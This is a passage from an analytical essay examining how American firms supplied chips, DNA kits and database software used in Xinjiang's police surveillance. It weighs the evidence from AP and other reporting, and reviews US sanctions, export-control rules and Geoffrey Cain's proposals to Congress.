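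Rubio and McGovern (2020) pointed out in *Letter to Bob Swan, Chief Executive Officer for Intel* that Sugon, a Chinese manufacturer with close ties to the military, built the machine, so the chipmakers' support was indirect. The computer's location suggests its purpose but doesn't prove it, and a guard turned away the reporter who went to look. Even so, the companies' ignorance is harder to accept for the 2019 upgrade, because the camps were already international news.

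IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* describes at least eight Chinese police projects whose documents required Intel and Nvidia chips to run software that detects Uyghurs. Intel condemned this and said it had not known about it and did not always control where its chips end up. Nvidia did not answer.

Intel's point is fair for a chip that passes through several dealers, but Intel and Nvidia also chose to work with surveillance firms. According to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, they partnered with China's three biggest to add AI to camera systems across the country, including in Xinjiang, until the US imposed sanctions. Intel also advertised in 2019 that it had worked with Hisign, which sold to Xinjiang police, to improve fingerprint readers. Intel says it has had no technical engagement with Hisign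 since 2024. Nvidia announced in 2022 that two Chinese surveillance firms were using its chips to train patrol drones and software that identifies people by how they walk. It told the AP that those relationships are over and that it does not currently work with Chinese police, but did not address the past. The companies' support was still indirect, but they knew the products were for surveillance.

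In October 2024 a vocational school in Xinjiang's Yanqi County contracted for a "smart campus" costing 796,900 yuan ($113,000). The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. Kondi found that the project called for 15 Hikvision face scanners, five at the cafeteria and ten at building entrances, each able to store 50,000 faces. When a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph. The facial recognition runs on ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia GeForce cards, the kind people buy for video games. Intel and Nvidia probably did not know about the sale, and export rules did not cover the chips. Some of the other parts Kondi lists, including another Nvidia card and 64 terabytes of storage, belong to a video-editing workstation and may not be used to watch students.

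### DNA equipment

A forensic DNA kit copies short stretches of the genome that vary between people, producing a profile that police can compare with others in a database. Cain told the Senate subcommittee that Thermo Fisher "was caught selling DNA collection equipment directly to Xinjiang police authorities", who used it to gather genetic data on Uyghurs. He cited a December 2017 Human Rights Watch report on the collection of DNA from millions of people in the region.

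Cain accuses Thermo Fisher of direct supply, and later evidence mostly supports him. The AP counts the company among those that knowingly sold to Chinese police or surveillance firms, and found evidence of Thermo Fisher products in Xinjiang's policing and data systems during the crackdown. Neither Cain nor the AP says how many kits the company sold there, so it is unclear how much of the mass collection depended on them.

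Thermo Fisher's website described DNA kits "designed" for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans", until the AP contacted the company in August 2025. The company replied that its kits work across global populations and "do not have the capability to distinguish among specific ethnic groups". Both statements could be true, because a kit can reliably identify individual Uyghurs without being able to tell a Uyghur from a Han Chinese. But the same website featured the work of a Chinese police researcher who had discussed using the kits to identify Uyghur and Manchu populations at a conference in 2016. Police need geneticists to infer ancestry from a DNA profile, because it requires comparison samples from each group.

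Thermo Fisher stopped sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, according to the Associated Press. The first halt came at least three years after the Human Rights Watch report. The company still promotes its kits to police elsewhere in China, and a regional halt does little to stop dealers in other provinces from reselling them in Xinjiang or Tibet. Some Chinese police laboratories also bought pipettes from the German firm Eppendorf in 2024, and Hitachi advertised DNA sequencers to Chinese police in 2021.

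### Storage and databases

Records from cameras and DNA kits are of limited use until police can store and link them. American firms supplied technology for this well before the mass detentions. Three engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government told the AP that in 2009 the region's police already used products from IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft, but that the databases were unconnected. After that year's riots, officials set out to build a central database with data from banks, railways and phone companies. They wanted complete information on suspicious people and on their relatives going back three generations. Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* that the authorities favoured Chinese hardware but kept foreign software because it performed better and worked with their existing systems.

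The table lists the AP's findings on five suppliers and the suppliers' replies. The Golden Shield, which Microsoft mentions, is China's national programme for digitising its police.

| Supplier | What the AP found | Direct or indirect | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | A 2022 post advertised hard drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that help police "control key persons" | Marketing aimed at police; the route of the sales is unclear | Follows all relevant laws |
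| Western Digital | Promoted its partnership with the camera maker Uniview at a police trade fair in 2024, months before the US sanctioned Uniview | Indirect, through Uniview | Follows all relevant laws |
| Dell and its then subsidiary VMware | Sold cloud software and storage to police, and to bodies that give police data, in Xinjiang and Tibet, as late as 2022 | Partly direct | Dell cites "rigorous due diligence" on export controls; VMware's current owner did not comment on the record |
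| Oracle | Its database software ran in Xinjiang's policing systems | Unclear | No comment on the record |
| Microsoft | Its server and database software ran in the same systems | Unclear | Found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" for Golden Shield updates |

Seagate's advertisement is damaging because "key persons" is the police term for people on a blacklist, so the company can hardly claim it did not know what the drives were for. Dell has a similar problem because in 2019 it promoted a laptop for Chinese police with "all-race recognition", which it had developed with the surveillance firm Yitu, and hosted an industry summit in Urumqi. Microsoft's answer covers the Golden Shield updates but not the databases in Xinjiang.

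Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026) examined government and corporate records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It found that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and that most projects now rely on Chinese distributors, especially the three largest telecoms companies. Foreign firms are still in the supply chain, but when they supply police indirectly through a Chinese telecoms company, it is much harder to show what they knew.

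### IBM, i2 and Landasoft

The AP's most important finding concerns i2, a program that searches records for links between people. IBM acquired it in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. By April 2015 Landasoft had similar software of its own, which it showed at a closed exposition in Xinjiang. That autumn it signed contracts with the region's police. "The platform is developed based on i2," a Landasoft project manager wrote in a leaked email. According to Kang, the IJOP ran on this software.

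That seems to conflict with Human Rights Watch's finding that CETC subsidiaries were behind the platform and its app. The AP's articles do not mention CETC. Both accounts could be right if CETC was the main contractor and Landasoft supplied the software for analysing people's records, but neither shows who did what.

IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has not allowed sales to police in Xinjiang or Tibet since 2015. It also says its records show no sale of i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. The leaked emails show IBM's agents selling i2 to Xinjiang police during the 2010s, but those sales might never have appeared in IBM's own records. If the 2014 date is right, Landasoft won its Xinjiang contracts after the partnership had ended, and it sold a copy of i2 rather than i2 itself. IBM would then be responsible for introducing the program and its reseller to the Chinese police,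 but not for selling them the IJOP.

IBM's earlier work is harder to defend. In August 2009, IBM cited the previous month's riots in Urumqi in a pamphlet that offered Chinese officials technology to "ensure urban safety and stability". The same year, according to the classified papers, it worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield. Huadi's blueprint included the words "Consolidate Communist Party rule". IBM calls any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and says it did not contemplate any misuse and could not control it today. But the blueprint stated a political purpose from the start, so repression was not an unforeseen use.

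Landasoft also opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in 2018, hoping to expand the cloud services it offered to police. Amazon says that Landasoft "consumed very limited cloud services for a brief period" and did not use them for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft says that Landasoft used a self-service portal that closed in 2021, and that any Landasoft data has since been deleted. The emails show why Landasoft wanted the accounts, but they don't establish that police software ran on them.

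### How police chose suspects

In Miller's summary of the book, Chinese firms built a "deep neural network" that could link millions of images and data points, and as the software learned to pick up patterns, Xinjiang began to experiment with predictive policing. The AP describes something closer to a filing system. Its account draws on internal documents, a leaked copy of Landasoft's software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang:

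1. The software combined data from a central police database into a dossier on each person.
2. It attached tags to people, such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad".
3. Administrators questioned them and worked out a risk score, often out of 100, with deductions for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or just being Uyghur.
4. The administrators decided whom to detain.

A clerk could do the scoring on paper, but the software could sort a whole population very quickly. In one week of 2017 the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were detained. The authorities had put Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher, in charge of collecting information on her neighbours. She watched an official click a button marked "Push Alert", which filled the screen with the names of people to be interrogated. Sidik and five former officers and administrators also said that officials set arrest quotas.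 Officials with a quota would have had to find suspects even without the software, so the weekly figure does not show how many people would otherwise have stayed free.

This evidence strengthens Cain's claim that American companies helped, and links some of their products more closely to the detentions than he did. It also supports his claims about trivial triggers and false positives. One of the tags was "Goes out at night". Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the system had classed as high-risk. A former officer also found that cameras often misidentified people.

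If databases and tags did much of the selecting, they mattered more than image recognition, and IBM, Oracle and Dell deserve more attention than the Microsoft researchers who improved it. Cain's 2023 testimony names none of these three companies. He gives neural networks too central a role, although facial recognition did help police follow people from place to place, and more advanced analysis may have run elsewhere in the system.

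The AP probably overstates its own case as well. It concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state, and Kang said in Amanpour and Company's *How U.S. Tech Created China’s Police State* (2025) that today's police apparatus would not have existed without them. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told the AP that China's own capability had been "close to zero". Weber is not a wholly independent source, since he had co-written an earlier report on the same suppliers, covered in Radio Free Asia's *US tech products enable Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang, researchers find*. His description may be true of the Golden Shield's early years, but by 2015 Landasoft could offer its own version of an American program, and the system survived when the flow of American technology slowed from 2019. Police also did not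 necessarily get everything that planners put in the blueprints. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 procurement notices, found that coordination of the equipment across China was "partial at best".

The US government had encouraged some of the sales. *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department offered a $35 webinar in 2007 on how to sell to China's security market, and that the American ambassador led a mission to promote US business in Xinjiang in 2010, a year after the riots. The government therefore shares the blame for the early sales, but this does not excuse Dell for the equipment it was still selling in 2022, when the abuses were widely known.

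## US sanctions and what Cain wants added

The US government first acted against surveillance companies over Xinjiang in October 2019, about two years after mass detention began. Its measures restrict American sales to the Chinese firms, American trading in their shares, and the use of their cameras in the US. Almost all of these measures target the Chinese firms, and Cain complains mainly that the Western suppliers have escaped punishment.

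### The Entity List

Exporting covered US goods or technology to a foreign organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List requires a licence. On 9 October 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations to the list. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, among them Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Dahua and iFlytek. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), gives the same reason for all 28: they "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in the campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

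A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations go on the list. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or is likely to. This is far less than a court would need to convict. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

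After a listing, exporters need a licence for every item subject to US export rules, however ordinary, whether the listed organisation is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. The department refuses applications by default and considers them case by case only for a few categories, such as equipment that protects against chemical or biological agents. The listing does not stop anyone from investing in the company, hiring its engineers or publishing research that it can read.

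### The Treasury investment list

The Treasury investment list covers "Chinese military-industrial complex companies". A June 2021 order set its present terms, which the White House's *Executive Order Addressing the Threat from Securities Investments* (2021) summarises. A company qualifies if it operates "or [has] operated" in China's defence or surveillance technology sector, or owns or controls a company that does, so it can be listed even after leaving the sector. Americans may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to track them. Foreign investors may still buy the shares, and Americans may still do other business with the company.

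Hikvision was among the first 59 companies on the list, The Washington Times (2021) reported. The U.S. Treasury added SenseTime on 10 December 2021. Its *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* says it did so because a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software to identify Uyghurs, and cites its patent applications. Six days later, the Treasury added Megvii and seven other companies. According to its *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, a Megvii subsidiary had created software that could recognise Uyghurs and send automated alarms to the authorities. Megvii told the South China Morning Post that the allegations were "ungrounded".

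The reasons for listing SenseTime and Megvii closely match the patents and the Huawei test report, so they may not be independent evidence. In the second notice, the Treasury also makes two claims that go beyond the public record. It calls Leon Technology, SenseTime's former partner, one of the key companies that helped build the IJOP, and it says that the police used the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, with its Intel and Nvidia chips, for predictive policing. If both claims are right, they settle points that journalists had left open, but the notice cites no documents for either.

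Cain told the Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the US had sanctioned "these individuals and their companies", meaning the AI leaders whom Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had trained. He is right about the companies, but the 2019 notice names no individuals. The people sanctioned over Xinjiang in the two Treasury notices are government officials: Chen Quanguo, the region's former Communist Party secretary, and Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, who each led its government. The sanctions on these officials are also harsher than those on the companies, because they freeze any property in the US and forbid almost all dealings with Americans. Cain seems to have confused sanctions on a company with sanctions on the people who run it.

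### Restrictions on Hikvision inside the US

Congress acted against Hikvision before the Commerce Department did, for a different reason. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act signed in August 2018 names the company among suppliers whose equipment might expose the US to spying. From August 2019 the law barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision's video surveillance equipment for purposes such as public safety and guarding government buildings. A year later it also barred them from contracting with firms that use such equipment.

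The Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the US, put Hikvision on its own list of security risks in March 2021. In November 2022 it stopped approving new Hikvision equipment for the same kinds of use. A federal appeals court upheld the listing in 2024 but told the commission to narrow its definition of "critical infrastructure". Hikvision lost American customers because of these rules. The rules do nothing directly about Xinjiang and would apply even if the company had never sold a camera there.

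### What three Americans could do with SenseTime

We can compare the measures by following a US chip-maker, a pension fund and a university that all want to deal with SenseTime.

| | Before 9 October 2019 | From 9 October 2019 | After December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-maker | Could sell it ordinary chips without a licence | Needed a licence, which the government presumed it would refuse | No change |
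| Pension fund | Could invest, directly or through a venture fund | No change | Could not buy its publicly traded shares, and had a limited time to sell any it held |
| University | Could do joint research and share equipment | Could still publish openly, but needed a licence to send it equipment, software or unpublished technology that export rules cover | No change for research; its endowment faced the same limits as the pension fund |

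MIT's position was the least clear. After the 2019 listing, it began to review a joint project with SenseTime, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by WorldECR (2019), a trade journal on export controls. *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019), from the law firm Hogan Lovells, advised research organisations to consider their dealings with the 28 listed entities carefully. A review was sensible, but the listing did not by itself require MIT to end the project.

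The trading ban on companies listed on 16 December 2021 took effect on 14 February 2022, and existing shareholders had until 16 December 2022 to sell, according to BankersOnline's *OFAC updates its lists* (2021). The same intervals would put SenseTime's dates at 8 February and 10 December 2022. The order forbids buying and selling but not holding, so if the pension fund missed the deadline to sell, it could have been stuck with its shares.

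### Effects

The clearest immediate effect of the Treasury's sanctions listing was that SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong flotation, as Feng and Fromer reported in *US sanctions DJI and AI firms including Megvii*. The company still raised money when the flotation went ahead without American buyers on 30 December 2021, less than three weeks after the sanctions.

Hikvision also kept growing, with revenue rising from about 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. The sanctions did not cripple the company, though it might have grown faster without them.

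The listings probably ended Intel and Nvidia's open partnerships with China's largest surveillance firms, but they did not keep the two companies' chips out of Xinjiang, as the 2024 contract for the school in Yanqi County shows. The Entity List includes the public security bureau of the corps that runs the school, but the school is a separate buyer.

Hikvision gave up its five Xinjiang projects the year after the Commerce Department listed the subsidiaries that ran them. The timing suggests the listings contributed to the decision, though investors and journalists had been pressuring the company for years. SenseTime left its Leon venture before SenseTime itself was listed, so the listing cannot have caused that exit, although the company may have expected to be listed.

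### Subsidiaries and resale

Hikvision's parent company had been on the Entity List for more than three years before the Commerce Department added its Xinjiang subsidiaries. That was possible because a listing does not automatically cover a separate company that the listed one owns. In September 2025 the department published a rule to extend listings to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule that November for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moves the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule is therefore not in force in December 2026, and an exporter may still supply an unlisted subsidiary, provided that the goods are not really for its listed parent and need no licence for another reason.

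Resale is harder to address by changing a definition. The Entity List already covers listed companies that buy through dealers, but the exporter has to find out who the final user is. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, after long denying it. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

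Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting the chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Because Megaspeed was Nvidia's own customer, Huang's defence is less reasonable than it would be for a dealer several steps away. His testimony is evidence of a gap in the controls, but it tells us nothing about Xinjiang because it does not establish who ended up with the computers.

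### Cloud access

A Chinese company can also rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. Cain (2024) wrote about this gap in *Patriotism over profit*, an opinion article in The Hill. He wanted the Commerce Department to stop American cloud services from helping the Chinese military, to investigate cloud sales and AI research in China, and to make companies disclose them. The government could also attach conditions to its own contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and use merger reviews to examine their business in China.

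The US has done part of this. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies wherever the data centre is. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries where the government fears diversion, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

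Microsoft had suggested controls on particular "entities of concern", which Cain rejected because he thinks no company in China can refuse the state. The new rule matches Cain's view on this point, since it applies according to where a company is headquartered, whatever its conduct. But the threshold makes the rule a poor defence against police surveillance. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. The school in Yanqi County needed only ten desktop computers, and a surveillance company like Landasoft could probably still open small cloud accounts well below the limit.

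### Nvidia's sales to China

The government has meanwhile relaxed its rules for some direct sales. The US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, but after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications case by case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed staff to approve applications faster.

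US policy allows Nvidia to sell chips from the H200's family to China under licence, and the company sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether it would start again, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

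Cain opposes the chip sales. He argues that the buyers are state-linked firms, many already under US sanctions, and that they will use the chips for surveillance and military expansion, according to *Geoffrey Cain*, Chicago's Morning Answer's summary of a May 2026 radio interview. In *Still Hooked on Beijing with Geoffrey Cain*, an undated American Compass podcast, he goes further and calls for a "hard break" with China.

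His argument is stronger for military and advanced AI research than for Xinjiang, where police built their system with older chips. Chinese substitutes are also good enough for many policing tasks, even if not for training the best models. Refusing to sell H200s might slow the next generation of surveillance tools, but it would probably not disable many existing ones.

### Cain's proposals to Congress

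Cain has never thought sanctions were sufficient. In August 2021 he told Strangio that sanctions on individual companies and people "attack a symptom, not the problem". He wanted the US and Britain to make companies register their real owners, so that governments could find and freeze the money that Chinese officials hide in the West. Registration would make the sanctions on officials such as Chen more effective, because a bank can't freeze an account without knowing whose it is, but it would do little about the supply of cameras and software.

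In his testimony that November, Cain asked Congress to pass the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, subsidise American chip-making, and make the Commerce Department publish regular reports with evidence for its sanctions. The first two became law within a year. The forced-labour act, signed in December 2021, makes US customs presume that anything produced in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer can prove otherwise. Cain expected the act to pressure China to curtail the surveillance, but it does not restrict the equipment going into Xinjiang.

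The third request is the strongest. In 2019 the US government justified listing Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and 25 other organisations in a single sentence, although the public evidence is much stronger against Hikvision than against Megvii. Publishing more of the evidence would let outsiders check a listing and let companies respond to it. Some evidence comes from intelligence sources and may need to stay secret, but the government could publish the rest, as the Treasury partly did in 2021.

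By 2023 Cain was focusing on the American companies. He asked the Senate subcommittee to consider two bills, both of which remain proposals. One would require public corporations to publish their due-diligence reports on China, including any human rights risks they found. This fairly modest requirement would have helped with Dell and Thermo Fisher, whose customers were hard for outsiders to identify. Companies might respond by looking less carefully, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard for the checks.

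The other bill would send executives to prison for helping to develop "any form of AI in partnership with a Chinese entity" if the Communist Party "will likely use that technology" for oppression. This wording is much too vague, because almost any work on images could help the police, and guilt would depend on what somebody else will probably do later. Companies and universities would have good reason to end all joint research with China, including work on medicine. The bill may also be too narrow, since a database or hard drive could help the police more than an AI model does and still not be covered.

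A narrower offence would avoid most of this. An executive who knowingly ships equipment to a listed police bureau without a licence already risks up to 20 years in prison for wilfully breaking export controls. But the law largely does not cover ordinary equipment that reaches the police through an unlisted buyer, such as a Chinese telecoms company. Congress could make it a crime to supply such equipment knowing that it is for a listed bureau, whoever the buyer is.

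### Cisco v. Doe

Victims themselves have lost one way to hold suppliers responsible. In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, sued the American network company Cisco, alleging that it had tailored technology for the Golden Shield to help the authorities find and persecute them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over some violations of international law. The statute does not mention companies that aid and abet violations, so the case depended on judges recognising that kind of claim.

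On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco v. Doe*, the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco and closed this route. Uyghurs suing IBM or Dell would have needed much the same argument, since the Chinese police carried out the detentions and the American companies at most helped. The ruling concerns existing law, so Congress can still give victims a right to sue. Such a law could require proof that the supplier knew what the police were doing, which would make it fairer than Cain's criminal bill and would put the evidence before a court.

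### Chips and copied models

Cain's views on state power had become more cautious by June 2026. That month the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and Anthropic took the models down for everyone. In *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), Cain objected that the government had published no evidence, and contrasted the order with ordinary export controls, whose published criteria a company can read and challenge. This position is consistent with his 2021 request for evidence, but it is also a good argument against his 2023 bill, whose criteria no executive could have applied with confidence.

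He also argued that the government had its priorities backwards, because it was selling China chips while withholding software from allies. Chips have to be manufactured, and China still can't make the best ones. A model is essentially a file, so once it leaks, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. A rival can also train a cheaper model on its outputs.

The distinction is useful, but Cain overstates both sides of it. Anthropic's users lost access, which shows that a government can control a model as long as the company keeps the file private. Huang's testimony six months later showed that chips also get past export controls. The Commerce Department has nonetheless moved in Cain's direction. Its November 2026 rule tightened control of chips in foreign data centres and deleted the export category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
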